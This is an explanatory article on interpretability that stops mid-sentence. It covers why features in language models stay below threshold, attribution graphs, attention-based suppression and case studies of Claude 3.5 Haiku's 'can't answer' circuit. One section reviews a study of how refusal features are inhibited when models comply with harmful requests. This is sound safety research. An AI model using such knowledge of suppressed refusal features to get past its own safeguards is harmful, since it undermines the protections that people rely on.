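# Absent activity in interpretability: explaining why an expected feature did not fire and what its silence did to the output

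## Features, thresholds and the question of silence

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain a neural network's outputs by what happens inside the network. For language models, researchers usually break the internal activity into features. A feature is a direction in that activity that tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or sarcasm. Researchers then explain an output by pointing to the features that were active when the model produced it. Absent activity refers to the features that stayed at zero, which such an explanation leaves out. Researchers seldom need to consider them. But when a model answers a question it would normally decline, or fails to draw an obvious connection between two facts, the explanation may be that an expected feature did not fire.

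### From text to features

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each place in the sequence is a token position. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, its embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information from earlier positions to later ones, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) part then works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the list at each position, so the list is a running total of the embedding and the output of every layer so far. Researchers call this total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next token.

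*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), which describes an open-source library of that name, gives two reasons against using MLP neurons as the units of an explanation. A single neuron tends to fire for many unrelated concepts, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. Neuron activations are also non-zero so often that it is hard to decide which neurons are firing and which are silent.

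Researchers therefore train a second network, called a dictionary, to express the activity as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. A sparse autoencoder is a dictionary that reconstructs the activity it receives. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so it can replace the layer's computation. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) presents a method for tracing a model's computation with transcoders.

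Both kinds of dictionary handle their input x at a token position in the same way. Every feature has an encoder vector e and a bias b, and the dictionary first computes the feature's pre-activation,

h = e · x + b,

which measures how far x points in the encoder's direction. The dictionary then compares h with a threshold θ. If h exceeds θ, the feature fires and its activation a equals h. If not, a is exactly 0. Every feature also has a decoder vector d, and the dictionary's output is the sum of a × d over all features, plus a constant. The training objective penalises errors in this output and usually also penalises activations above zero, and the tension between the two leaves only a few features active at a time.

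The threshold depends on the design. The sparse autoencoders in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which were trained on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, have a threshold of zero. JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold. A TopK dictionary keeps the K largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero, so a feature can go silent merely because other features had larger pre-activations.

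The exact zero makes silence easy to define, but it doesn't show how close a feature came to firing. Suppose two features have a threshold of 1.0, and on some prompt their pre-activations are 0.9 and −4. Both activations are 0, but the shortfall, meaning the threshold minus the pre-activation, is 0.1 for the first and 5 for the second. Someone who wants to know why a feature failed to fire would treat these two cases very differently.

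### Attribution graphs and interventions

A list of active features does not show how they led to the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with an attribution graph, a diagram of how the active features on one prompt influence each other and the logits. The researchers first replace the model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. After this replacement, an 18-layer research model gave the same top token as before on only about half of a set of test prompts. When the researchers study a single prompt, they therefore add back whatever the transcoder missed on that prompt as an error term. They also freeze the attention patterns (which positions the model draws information from) and certain scaling factors at their values from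 the real run.

After these adjustments the stand-in reproduces the model's output on that prompt exactly, and the thresholds are the only nonlinearity left. Everything between one feature's activation and the next feature's pre-activation is addition and multiplication. The edge from a source feature to a target feature then has a simple weight,

edge = a × w,

where a is the activation of the source and w is the strength of the connection. In the plainest case, which Dunefsky and colleagues derived for two features at the same token position, w is the dot product of the source's decoder vector with the target's encoder vector. It does not depend on the prompt at all, while a does. Connections that run through attention heads add further terms. The incoming edges of a feature sum to its pre-activation, some of them positive and some negative.

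The nodes of the graph are the active features, the token embeddings, the error terms and the logits. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph to the parts with the most influence on the output. Their default settings cut the number of nodes about tenfold and lose about 20% of the behaviour explained. The pruned graph can be quite easy to read. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a graph for the small open model Gemma 2 (2B) on the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Features for Texas become active first and then activate features that promote "Austin", while some shortcut paths lead directly from Dallas to Austin.

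Such a graph is still a hypothesis about the model, because the transcoder may compute the right outputs in a different way than the model does. Researchers test it by setting a feature to a chosen value during a run of the real model and observing what changes. On the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes to "NDAG", Ameisen and colleagues flipped the sign of the features for each word in turn, and the features for the matching initial weakened. Over many pairs of features, the influence computed from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the earlier feature off. That is good but well short of exact, and the predictions get worse as more layers separate the intervention from the measurement.

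This procedure can also be applied to a feature that was silent. In the library that Hanna and colleagues describe, the user specifies a layer, a token position, a feature and a new value, and gets back the new logits and the new activations of the other features. The same line of code can set a silent feature to 5.0 or an active one to zero.

### What the graph leaves out

Ameisen and colleagues describe this problem among the limitations of their method. The method is convenient because it looks at a small number of features, but this relies on the assumption that "only active features are involved in the mechanism underlying a model's responses". They note that the assumption can fail when other features suppress a feature whose inactivity is key to the response. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for known people or known answers suppress a group of "can't answer" features. To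 explain why the model invents an answer on some prompt, researchers have to explain why the "can't answer" features were off, and by default these features are not in the graph.

A researcher who already suspects a particular silent feature can add it by hand. But much of the appeal of attribution graphs is that they reveal mechanisms nobody had thought of, which is lost if the researcher must guess the feature first. Guessing blindly is also hopeless at the current scale. The largest dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Haiku has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 fire at a token position, leaving more than 99.999% silent. Even if every position in a hundred-token prompt activated entirely different features, only 23,500 would fire across the prompt, under 0.1% of the dictionary.

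Lindsey and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode, still list this gap among the field's open questions, noting that the graphs explain why a model behaved one way on a prompt but not why it did not behave another way. Newer tools also start from active features. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model to label graphs, but the prompt for the first step supplies only the 50 most influential features that activated, which excludes silent features before labelling begins.

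When an expected feature does not fire, we can ask why it stayed silent and whether its silence changed the output. Adding the feature to a graph helps explain only why it stayed silent. As with any other feature, its incoming edges sum to its pre-activation and show what pushed it up and what pushed it down. Its outgoing edges are all zero, because each is a product with the feature's own activation, which is 0. This holds whether the silence decided the output or had no effect on it, so finding the effect requires an intervention that turns the feature on.

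An intervention that turns on a silent feature needs a sensible activation value. Templeton and colleagues found that their features can steer a model's behaviour, so forcing the Golden Gate Bridge feature high would probably disturb an answer about bread. It would be odd to conclude from this that the feature's silence explains the original answer. Whether a silence mattered depends on what would have happened if the feature had fired as it plausibly could have, for instance at the strength it reaches on a similar prompt where it does fire (a comparison prompt).

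Knowing why a feature did not fire does not tell us what its silence did to the output, or vice versa. A feature may fall just short of its threshold without affecting the output, because other features do the same job. Another feature may come nowhere near firing and still be the missing step in a chain of reasoning.

### Silent, suppressed, dead, and two active look-alikes

Several different things go by similar names in this literature, and confusing them leads to the wrong experiment.

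A feature is silent at a token position if its activation there is zero. Calling a feature silent doesn't explain why it didn't fire or imply that anything went wrong. For example, we would expect the Golden Gate Bridge feature to be silent at every token of a bread recipe.

A silent feature is suppressed if the positive contributions to its pre-activation (its drive) would carry it past the threshold without the negative contributions (its inhibition). The standard example is the "can't answer" features in Haiku on a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan. A feature is undriven if its drive would fall short even without any inhibition, so searching for what suppressed it is wasted effort. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, presumably gets little drive from the bread recipe.

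Dead features never fire on any input. Their silence results from a failure in training the dictionary and gives no information about the prompt. Since nobody can check every input, Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it did not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens. By this test, about 2% of features were dead in their dictionary of 1 million features, 35% in the one of 4 million, and 65% (some 22 million features) in the one of 34 million. A few of these may fire only on very rare concepts, but a randomly chosen silent feature in the largest dictionary is still more likely than not to be dead.

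Some active units make certain outputs less likely by firing. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) calls them suppression neurons, and one of its examples is a neuron that lowers the logits of tokens containing an open parenthesis. The term is easy to confuse with "suppressed feature", which means a feature that has been kept from firing. Suppression neurons are common, and towards the last layers of the 11 models examined in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), they come to outnumber neurons that promote a group of tokens. The case studies in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) include both kinds, from the last layers of OLMo-7B, another open model.

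Dictionary features can have the same effect. When Ameisen and colleagues traced the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the active basketball features had negative edges to the logit for "football". So when a model fails to output something, the reason may be an active feature that an ordinary attribution graph already shows, and the graph is worth checking before searching the inactive features.

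The remaining case is a unit that encodes an absence, responding more strongly when some concept is missing from the input. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny image classifier to separate pictures with a green pixel from pictures without one. The output node for "no green pixel" takes positive input from a channel that responds to red and blue and negative input from the channel that responds to green, so its value is positive when green is missing and negative when green is present. On a picture without green, the green channel is silent, and the missing pixel affects the classification through the node's activity. If the node were a feature with a threshold inside a larger network, a green pixel would activate the green channel and make the node a suppressed feature.

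## Why a feature stays below its threshold

We can explain why a feature didn't fire by listing the contributions to its pre-activation, just as we would for a feature that fired. But this method holds the attention pattern fixed, so it can't explain cases where the feature stayed silent because the model didn't attend to the relevant token.

### The parts of the pre-activation

Consider a transcoder feature at one token position, and hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the real run. The feature's pre-activation is

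h = b + Σ a_s × w_s + r.

Here b is the feature's bias, and each a_s × w_s is the incoming edge from an upstream feature s. Token embeddings enter the sum in the same way, with an activation of 1. The last term, r, is the contribution of the error terms.

The strength w_s covers every route from source to target that does not pass through another feature. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that this direct effect can run through the residual stream alone or also through the OV matrix of an attention head, a fixed linear map that determines what the head writes when it attends to a position. Ameisen and colleagues expand w_s into a sum over all such routes. For each route, they multiply the source's decoder vector by the OV matrices and attention weights of the heads along the way, and take the dot product with the target's encoder vector. An attention weight is the share of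 a head's attention, between 0 and 1, that goes to a given position. Apart from the normalisation factors, the attention weights are the only part of w_s that changes between prompts.

All of these terms have values whether or not the feature fires. Researchers find a node's incoming edges with one backward pass from that node, so explaining one silent feature takes one extra pass.

If we group the positive contributions from upstream features and embeddings into the drive D and the negative ones into the inhibition I, the pre-activation becomes

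h = b + D + I + r.

Keeping the error contribution r separate makes sense because nobody knows what it consists of. A silent feature is suppressed if b + D + r exceeds the threshold θ and undriven otherwise, so an undriven feature may well receive inhibition too.

Drive and inhibition depend on how finely we divide the sum. If a source contributes +3 through one attention head and −2 through another, an attribution graph shows a single edge of +1, while counting each route separately gives a drive of 3 and an inhibition of −2. The pre-activation is the same either way, but drive and inhibition figures from different tools may not be comparable.

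*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu et al., 2024) examines a feature in GPT-2 Small that fires on tokens inside square brackets. Opening brackets drive the feature and closing brackets inhibit it. In the input "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", the main positive source contributes 102.6% of the feature's activation at the "2", so the other terms nearly cancel out. At the "3", which comes after one closing bracket, the same source contributes 314.2%, and the other terms subtract 214.2%, mostly because of a feature for the closing bracket. The activation value alone would not reveal this inhibition.

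### Comparing two prompts

An inactive upstream feature contributes exactly zero to the target, so the list of contributions does not show sources that should have been active but weren't. Comparing with a prompt on which the target does fire reveals these missing sources.

Write a, w and r for the values on the comparison prompt and a′, w′ and r′ for those on the prompt where the feature was silent. The bias is the same on both and cancels. The difference in pre-activation is

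h − h′ = Σ (a_s − a′_s) × (w_s + w′_s)/2 + Σ (w_s − w′_s) × (a_s + a′_s)/2 + (r − r′),

where the sums run over sources that were active on at least one of the prompts. Multiplying out the brackets confirms that the formula is exact. Its first part is the effect of changed activations, its second part the effect of changed attention (together with any change in normalisation), and its last part the effect of changed error. Averaging over the two prompts is a convention. If we used the values from one prompt instead, the total would be the same, but the first two parts would share it out differently whenever a source changed in both activation and connection strength.

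If the last part is large, the two prompts differ in something the dictionary did not capture, and naming a particular suppressor would be premature. Such gaps occur in practice. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a request written in scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, and they could not trace the response back any further.

In a TopK dictionary, θ can also change between prompts because the competing features set it. A feature could have the same pre-activation on both prompts but fire on only one because its competitors were stronger on the other. The difference in shortfall then includes the change in θ. Users of the circuit-tracer library may now encounter this, since Neuronpedia (2026) reports that the library has added support for TopK transcoders.

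### A worked example

Suppose a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 1.0, and the bias and error contribution are both zero. On a question about an unknown person, the dialogue format contributes +2.0 and the unfamiliar name +1.5. On a question about a well-known person, the dialogue format still contributes +2.0, but the unfamiliar-name feature is off and a known-entity feature contributes −3.0. The last two columns of the table show the known-name prompt with one thing changed at a time.

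| Contribution | Unknown name | Known name | Known name, +1.5 restored | Known name, inhibition removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue format | +2.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Unfamiliar name | +1.5 | 0 | +1.5 | 0 |
| Known entity | 0 | −3.0 | −3.0 | 0 |
| Pre-activation | 3.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Result | fires at 3.5 | silent, shortfall 2.0 | silent, shortfall 0.5 | fires at 2.0 |

The pre-activation drops by 4.5 between the first two columns, 1.5 from lost drive and 3.0 from new inhibition. Restoring the lost drive alone leaves the feature silent, while removing the inhibition alone makes it fire. The inhibition therefore explains the silence, and the feature is suppressed on the known-name prompt.

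Partly removing the inhibition can make the feature fire. With a drive of 2.0 and a threshold of 1.0, the feature fires once the inhibition is weaker than −1.0, so the known-entity feature would have to lose more than two thirds of its effect. If we also restore the +1.5, the inhibition only has to be weaker than −2.5, which is a loss of just over a sixth. Two changes that are each too small to make the feature fire can therefore do so together, and someone who tests one source at a time would conclude that neither matters.

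Now suppose that the dialogue format contributed only +0.8. On the known-name prompt, the pre-activation would be −2.2, and the inhibition of −3.0 would still be by far the largest contribution. But removing the inhibition would raise the pre-activation only to 0.8, which is below the threshold. The feature would now be undriven, even though the list of contributions looks much the same as before. The largest negative contribution is therefore not necessarily what kept the feature silent.

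These calculations assume that we can change one contribution without changing the others. In a running model, switching off the known-entity feature also changes whatever else that feature influences. Ameisen and colleagues add that parts of the model that were inactive at first may turn on and dampen the effect of an intervention. This example is loosely based on the real "can't answer" circuit, which the next section covers.

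### When attention passes over the source

Attention alone can keep a feature below its threshold, even when the source activations don't change. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 1.0 and its only source is at an earlier token. The source would contribute 4.0 if an attention head gave that token a weight of 1. If the weight is 0.6, the source contributes 2.4 and the feature fires. If the weight is 0.05, the source contributes 0.2 and the feature stays silent, with a shortfall of 0.8. The feature would have fired at any weight above 0.25.

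The source was equally active in both cases, so the changed-attention part of the formula accounts for the whole difference of 2.2. The silent feature is undriven by the definition above, since it has a drive of 0.2 and no inhibition. But unlike a feature whose source was never active, this one was silent because the model computed the information at the earlier token and failed to move it to where the feature could use it. We can call this a failure of transport. Looking for a suppressor or checking whether the source was active would not reveal it.

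Attention weights vary enough to matter. In the bracket circuit, Ge and colleagues found that one second-layer head carried an average of 83.8% of the main positive contributions. Tokens just after an opening bracket attend strongly to it, and this attention weakens as the sentence goes on. The contribution to the in-bracket feature weakens with it, although the bracket itself has not changed.

An attribution graph computed with fixed attention gives little sign of such a failure. The graph for the silent prompt would show an edge of 0.2, which pruning would probably remove. The graph for the comparison prompt would show an edge of 2.4 but would not explain why the head attended to that token. Comparing the two graphs shows that attention changed, but neither graph includes the cause.

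Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this can hide a lot. In their graph for the made-up acronym "NDAG", the word "National" has almost no influence on the output, and they suspect that its main role was to direct attention. On a multiple-choice question about the year in which World War II ended, their graph traces the answer "B" back to the "B" in the list of options. It doesn't show how the model chose 1945 over 1776 and 1865, which is the interesting part. The gap is larger when we ask why a feature stayed inactive, because we would also want to know why no information came from the other two options.

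### Crediting attention to pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended Anthropic's attribution graphs to cover part of this gap. Their starting point is how a head arrives at its attention weights. The position that receives information is the query position, and the positions it might draw from are the key positions. For every key position k, the head computes a score from the residual streams at the two positions,

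score(q, k) = x_q · W x_k,

where W is a fixed matrix that combines the head's query and key weights. A softmax then turns the scores into attention weights, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials over all key positions.

The score is linear in x_q and also linear in x_k. Kamath and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of every layer, which allowed them to write each x as a sum of feature activations times feature vectors, plus a bias and an error. When they multiply out the product, each pair of features contributes

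a_i × a_j × (v_i · W v_j),

where i is a feature at the query position, j is a feature at the key position, and v is a feature's vector. These terms, called QK attributions, add up to the score together with the bias and error terms. Ge and colleagues had used the same decomposition on GPT-2 Small. They proposed tracing the output back through the ordinary edges first, then explaining the attention those edges depend on, and repeating this for attention that depends on earlier attention.

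QK attributions are only useful if we know which heads to look at. Kamath and colleagues therefore computed head loadings, which measure how much of each edge each head accounts for. If two features are several layers apart, information can take a huge number of routes through the heads in between. They avoided this by building graphs whose nodes are features of the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge passes through the heads of only one layer. The drawback is that the edges through the MLP layers are no longer exactly linear.

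In the clearest example from Kamath and colleagues, a feature stays inactive, in effect, because information isn't carried to it. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow and "No" when the prompt says red. A feature for plausible properties of things fires only on the yellow prompt, and a feature for discordant statements fires only on the red one. The researchers traced both features back and found that they receive strong input from features on the word "banana". These inputs differ somewhat between the prompts, but not in a way that explains why only one of the two features fires on each.

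On the yellow prompt, the "discordant statements" feature was silent because the attention heads that would have activated it paid little attention to "banana". These heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two clash, while another group does so when they match. Pairs of yellow and banana features raise the attention score in the matching heads and lower it in the clashing heads, and pairs of red and banana features do the reverse. The researchers tested this by strengthening a red feature and weakening a yellow one, only in the query-side input to these heads. On the yellow prompt, attention to "banana" then fell in the matching heads and rose in the clashing heads, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

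### Attention that did not happen

Kamath and colleagues can compute QK attributions for every key position, including those that received almost no attention weight, and the attributions can be negative. If we suspect a head should have attended to a particular token, we can look up which pairs of features raised that token's attention score and which lowered it.

A low attention weight doesn't imply a low score. The weights in a head add up to 1, so a token can lose attention simply because another token's score rose. In the example where attention fell from 0.6 to 0.05, if only one other token competes for attention, the logarithm of the ratio between the two weights equals the difference between the two scores. That difference fell by 3.35, from ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, to ln(0.05/0.95), or about −2.94. The source's score may have fallen by 3.35, or it may have stayed the same while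 the other token's score rose by 3.35. In the second case, the QK attributions at the source would be identical on both prompts and couldn't explain the drop in attention.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) notes that scores before the softmax show how strongly a feature takes part in attention, but not whether its contribution is enough to outweigh the competing tokens. For two chosen tokens, we can subtract the QK attributions at one from those at the other, which exactly accounts for the logarithm of the ratio between their attention weights. But we have to choose the competing token first, and a long prompt may have hundreds. Kamath and colleagues say they have no automatic way to find the important inhibitory effects and still look for them by hand.

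A second difficulty is that a pair of features contributes zero if either one is silent, because the pair's contribution is the product of their activations. In the multiple-choice example, the heads attend to the right option partly because a "correct answer" feature is active there. If the model had not recognised 1945 as correct, that feature would have been silent, the heads would have attended elsewhere, and the missing pair would not appear among the attributions. We would again need a comparison prompt to find the pair, and we would then have to explain why the feature was silent.

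Every head loading into a silent feature is zero, because the formula that Kamath and colleagues give for the attention part of an edge includes the target's activation as a factor. Without this factor, the formula would measure how much each head writes in the direction of the feature's vector. These values would be informative, but they would not add up to the pre-activation, because these graphs do not use the sparse autoencoders' encoders. Transcoder graphs are still better for computing the exact sum.

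Focusing on a single head is also risky. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in an informal update from Anthropic's interpretability team, reported significant evidence of attention superposition, where the model spreads one attention behaviour over several heads. Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of heads to change one simple behaviour, repeating a name from earlier in the text. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a token, later heads start attending to it. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many heads for the same effect. If one head fails to carry the information, others may still carry it, so it would be safer to add up the contributions of all heads before concluding that the information didn't arrive.

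*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes additional training that simplifies a model's attention by making it sparse. In one case study, five pairs of key and query positions in the late layers carried 80% of the attribution between a group of features and an output token. With so few connections, it would be much easier to check whether one was missing, although an explanation of the retrained model may not hold for the original. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) describes a way to look for the relevant directions in queries and keys without a trained dictionary, which may lack the right features.

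### A score for suppressed features

The examples so far start from a feature chosen in advance. In *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, Swain and Dutta (2026) measured suppression across many features at once, studying those that language models use to refuse harmful requests. They too distinguish undriven from suppressed features, and argue that suppression matters for safety because a suppressed feature that would have led to a refusal may look just like an unused one.

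Their score, Counterfactual Activation Potential or CAP, multiplies three quantities. The first is encoder alignment,

α = e · x̄,

where e is the feature's encoder vector and x̄ is the residual stream averaged over the token positions of the prompt. Suppression strength is

γ = Σ |w_s| × ā_s,

where the sum runs over the suppressors, meaning the active features whose connection w_s to the target is below −0.01, and ā_s is a suppressor's average activation over the prompt. Criticality, SC, is the fraction of refused prompts on which the model complied after the researchers set the feature to zero. They average α and γ over the refused prompts and standardise each across a model's features, so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The score is

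CAP = z_α × z_γ × SC.

To see whether suppression changes in practice, Swain and Dutta compared pairs of prompts that made the same request, where the model refused one and answered the other. For ten features in each of three instruction-tuned models (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B-IT), they report how the feature's activation and suppression strength changed from the refused prompt to the answered one. The 30 features divide as follows.

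| | Suppression rose | Suppression fell |
|---|---|---|
| Activation fell | 19 | 1 |
| Activation rose | 2 | 8 |

With one exception, activation fell only where the measured suppression rose. In the most extreme case, suppression quadrupled and the feature's average activation fell from 59.6 to 11.9. This is a strong association for 30 features, and we would expect it if suppression was lowering the activations.

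The pattern did not hold in Gemma-2-2B, a base model trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Suppression strength rose 3.2- to 6.6-fold for all ten features, but only three lost activation. One stayed at an activation of exactly 90.5 while its suppression rose 4.7-fold, and another feature's activation rose from 1.3 to 24.3. Swain and Dutta suggest that some of these features fire only while the model is writing its answer, and that others responded to the longer, more elaborate wording of the second prompt. They may be right, but a feature can become more active under stronger inhibition only if its positive contributions grew even more or if the measure of inhibition is wrong. A matching figure for the positive contributions would help decide between these two explanations, but the score doesn't include one.

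### What the score measures

Encoder alignment, the dot product e · x, is the sum of drive, inhibition and the error contribution, although it is meant to measure how strongly the input drives a feature. The residual stream x already contains the suppressors' output, so e · x equals the whole pre-activation apart from the bias.

Swain and Dutta call a feature suppressed when its alignment is positive and its suppressors are active. In the worked example, the "can't answer" feature has an alignment of −1.0 and a suppression strength of 3.0 on the known-name prompt, so it would not count as suppressed, although removing the inhibition makes it fire. The rule can also classify a feature as suppressed when it would stay silent without the inhibition. For example, a feature with a drive of 0.9, an inhibition of −0.4 and a threshold of 1.0 would count as suppressed because its alignment is +0.5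 and its suppressors are active, but its drive alone is below the threshold. Adding the suppression strength back to the alignment would give a better estimate of the drive to compare with the threshold, 2.0 in the first case and 0.9 in the second.

The same problem affects how to read the matched prompts. Only one feature lost activation without a rise in suppression, and Swain and Dutta interpret this as a fall in its encoder alignment. But an active feature's activation is its alignment plus a constant, so whenever activation falls, alignment falls too. Their data show whether the measured inhibition rose, but not whether the drive also fell.

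The measure of inhibition is also incomplete, because Swain and Dutta compute w_s as the plain dot product of the suppressor's decoder and the target's encoder, which leaves out attention. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which also uses a separate transcoder for each layer, keeps the frozen attention patterns in its edges. Without them, an edge describes one feature's effect on another at the same token position. But the suppression strength uses activations averaged over the whole prompt, so a suppressor that fires only on the third token counts against a feature that would fire on the twentieth, even though the two can interact only through attention. The measure also misses real inhibition that travels through attention, like that from the closing brackets in GPT-2 Small. Swain and Dutta acknowledge that their edges come from fixed weights and that their interventions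 check these edges only for the features they tested.

Multiplying standardised values creates another difficulty, because two negative numbers have a positive product. A feature with below-average alignment and below-average suppression therefore gets a positive score. Swain and Dutta note this, but they still say that the score is high only when all three quantities are high, and they treat a high score as a sign that a feature is well aligned and strongly suppressed. In Gemma-3-4B-IT, one feature has a z_α of −0.719, a z_γ of −0.684 and a criticality of 0.717, which gives a score of 0.353, the fifth highest in the model. Features with both values below average account for six of the ten highest scores in that model, six of ten in Qwen3-1.7B and five of ten in Llama-3.2-1B.

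This weakens their conclusion that the score identifies the features that lose activation on the answered prompts. The three features in Gemma-3-4B-IT that lost the most activation all get their positive scores from two below-average values. The matched-prompt results for this model also omit the four highest-scoring features. This criticism doesn't affect the link between suppression and activation across the 30 features, because that link doesn't depend on the score.

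The study chose its candidate features with a statistical filter that only accepts features that fire on a number of refused prompts, so a feature that inhibition keeps silent on every prompt in the dataset could never become a candidate. On the matched prompts, most features lost activation, but none of the 20 that did fell to zero on average, and the largest average fall was 80%. These are averages over token positions, so some features may have gone silent at particular tokens, but the published figures don't show whether any did.

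Swain and Dutta also tested directly whether the suppressors they had identified lower a feature's activation. They kept the prompt the same and multiplied the suppressors' activations by two, four and eight. The feature's activation fell by an average of 24%, 35% and 42%. When they instead multiplied the activations of randomly chosen active features from the same layers by eight, it fell by only 6%. So the suppressors' effect matches what their negative edges predict, at least in direction.

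The losses grow more slowly than they would if the suppressors' contributions simply added up. Doubling the suppressors would then add their normal contribution once more, quadrupling would add it three times and the eightfold increase seven times. A 24% loss from doubling would become 72% from quadrupling, and the eightfold increase would silence the feature completely. The measured losses level off long before that. The model's normalisation may shrink the effect of very large activations, or other features may compensate. The averages could also mix some features that quickly fall to zero with others that hardly respond. In any of these cases, the suppression strength is better evidence of which features push a target down than of how much inhibition we would have to remove before it fired.

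## Inhibition in trained networks

Suppression mostly weakened the features that Swain and Dutta studied without turning them off. The best-documented case of suppression changing a language model's answer involves the "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025).

### How Haiku comes to answer or decline

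Haiku first learned to continue text, and a plausible guess is often the best continuation. When it continues the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside a dialogue, it writes "Pickleball", although it has no information about anyone of that name. Later training taught it to avoid such guesses when it answers as an assistant. If a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replies with an apology that it can't find a record of him.

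Lindsey and colleagues computed an attribution graph for the first token of this apology. Features related to sport still promote the name of a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features promotes "I apologize" more strongly. These features respond to text in which the assistant questions a premise or admits that it lacks information. They receive input directly from features that fire on almost any exchange between a human and an assistant, which suggests they are on by default. They receive more input from a group of "unknown name" features. The tokens of the name and a general first-name feature are enough to activate that group, so Haiku seems to treat any name as unknown unless something intervenes.

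Haiku answers "Basketball" to the same question about Michael Jordan. The researchers traced back from the "can't answer" features on this prompt and found that each was either silent or weaker than on the Batkin prompt. Features for Michael Jordan activate features for known entities and known answers, which have negative edges to the "can't answer" features.

If this account is right, switching on the known-answer and known-entity features should make Haiku guess. When the researchers did this on the Batkin prompt, Haiku named seemingly random sports, including chess. Inhibiting the known-answer features on the Jordan prompt sometimes made Haiku reply with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

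The circuit also helps explain an error. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, Haiku declined. On the Batson prompt, the "can't answer" features were active and none of the known-answer features were. Switching the known-answer features on made Haiku invent a paper, and stronger interventions had a larger effect.

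Several features for known entities and known answers were active on the Karpathy prompt, but more weakly than on the Jordan prompt. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku recognised the name without knowing any of the papers, and that this recognition was enough to suppress the refusal. When they substantially inhibited these features, the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features became more active, and Haiku eventually declined to answer.

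Activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt did not produce a refusal. This result alone is compatible with the circuit, because the extra drive may not be enough to overcome the remaining inhibition, as in the worked example with the +1.5 restored. But the interventions that did work needed strengths well above the features' normal activations, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

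The way Lindsey and colleagues intervene also limits what we can infer about individual features. In their introductory example, they inhibit a feature by clamping it to a negative multiple of its original value. This removes the feature's inhibition of its targets and also drives them, because a negative activation times a negative weight is positive. If they did the same here, the "can't answer" feature could have fired even if nothing else was driving it. Their procedure also fixes the activations before a chosen layer at the values the graph predicts, so some changes in other features agree with the graph by construction. The changed answers are therefore better evidence than the changed features, which is also their view.

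"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports individual prompts without success rates. It also says that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and that the published cases are examples of success. I am therefore confident that such a circuit exists in Haiku, but much less confident about how many of Haiku's false answers it explains.

### Related evidence in other models

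Like Haiku, Gemma 2 shows signs of this mechanism. Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find features for known and unknown entities. According to *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026), they found that known-entity features suppress refusals in Gemma 2. Lindsey and colleagues see their own results as support for this earlier work.

For newer models the evidence is less direct. Kazei's own experiments were on how small models come to refuse, mainly Qwen3-1.7B. On 784 factual questions, this model answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and declined 147. Every refusal was on a question about the period after its training data ends. Pushing the model's late internal state along a single direction turned most wrong answers into the opening words of a refusal, but only about a third of those became complete refusals. Pushing in the opposite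 direction turned most refusals into false answers and left correct answers intact.

Kazei found no feature specific to false answers and suggests that Qwen3-1.7B gives them when it tries to answer as usual but lacks the fact. On this account, the model answers by default, whereas Haiku declines by default. A model with 1.7 billion parameters may work differently from Haiku, or its developers may have trained it less heavily to decline.

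A similar picture comes from Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, who tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, including members of the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Ministral 3 families. They measured a margin,

Δ = (highest logit of an answering token) − (highest logit of an abstaining token),

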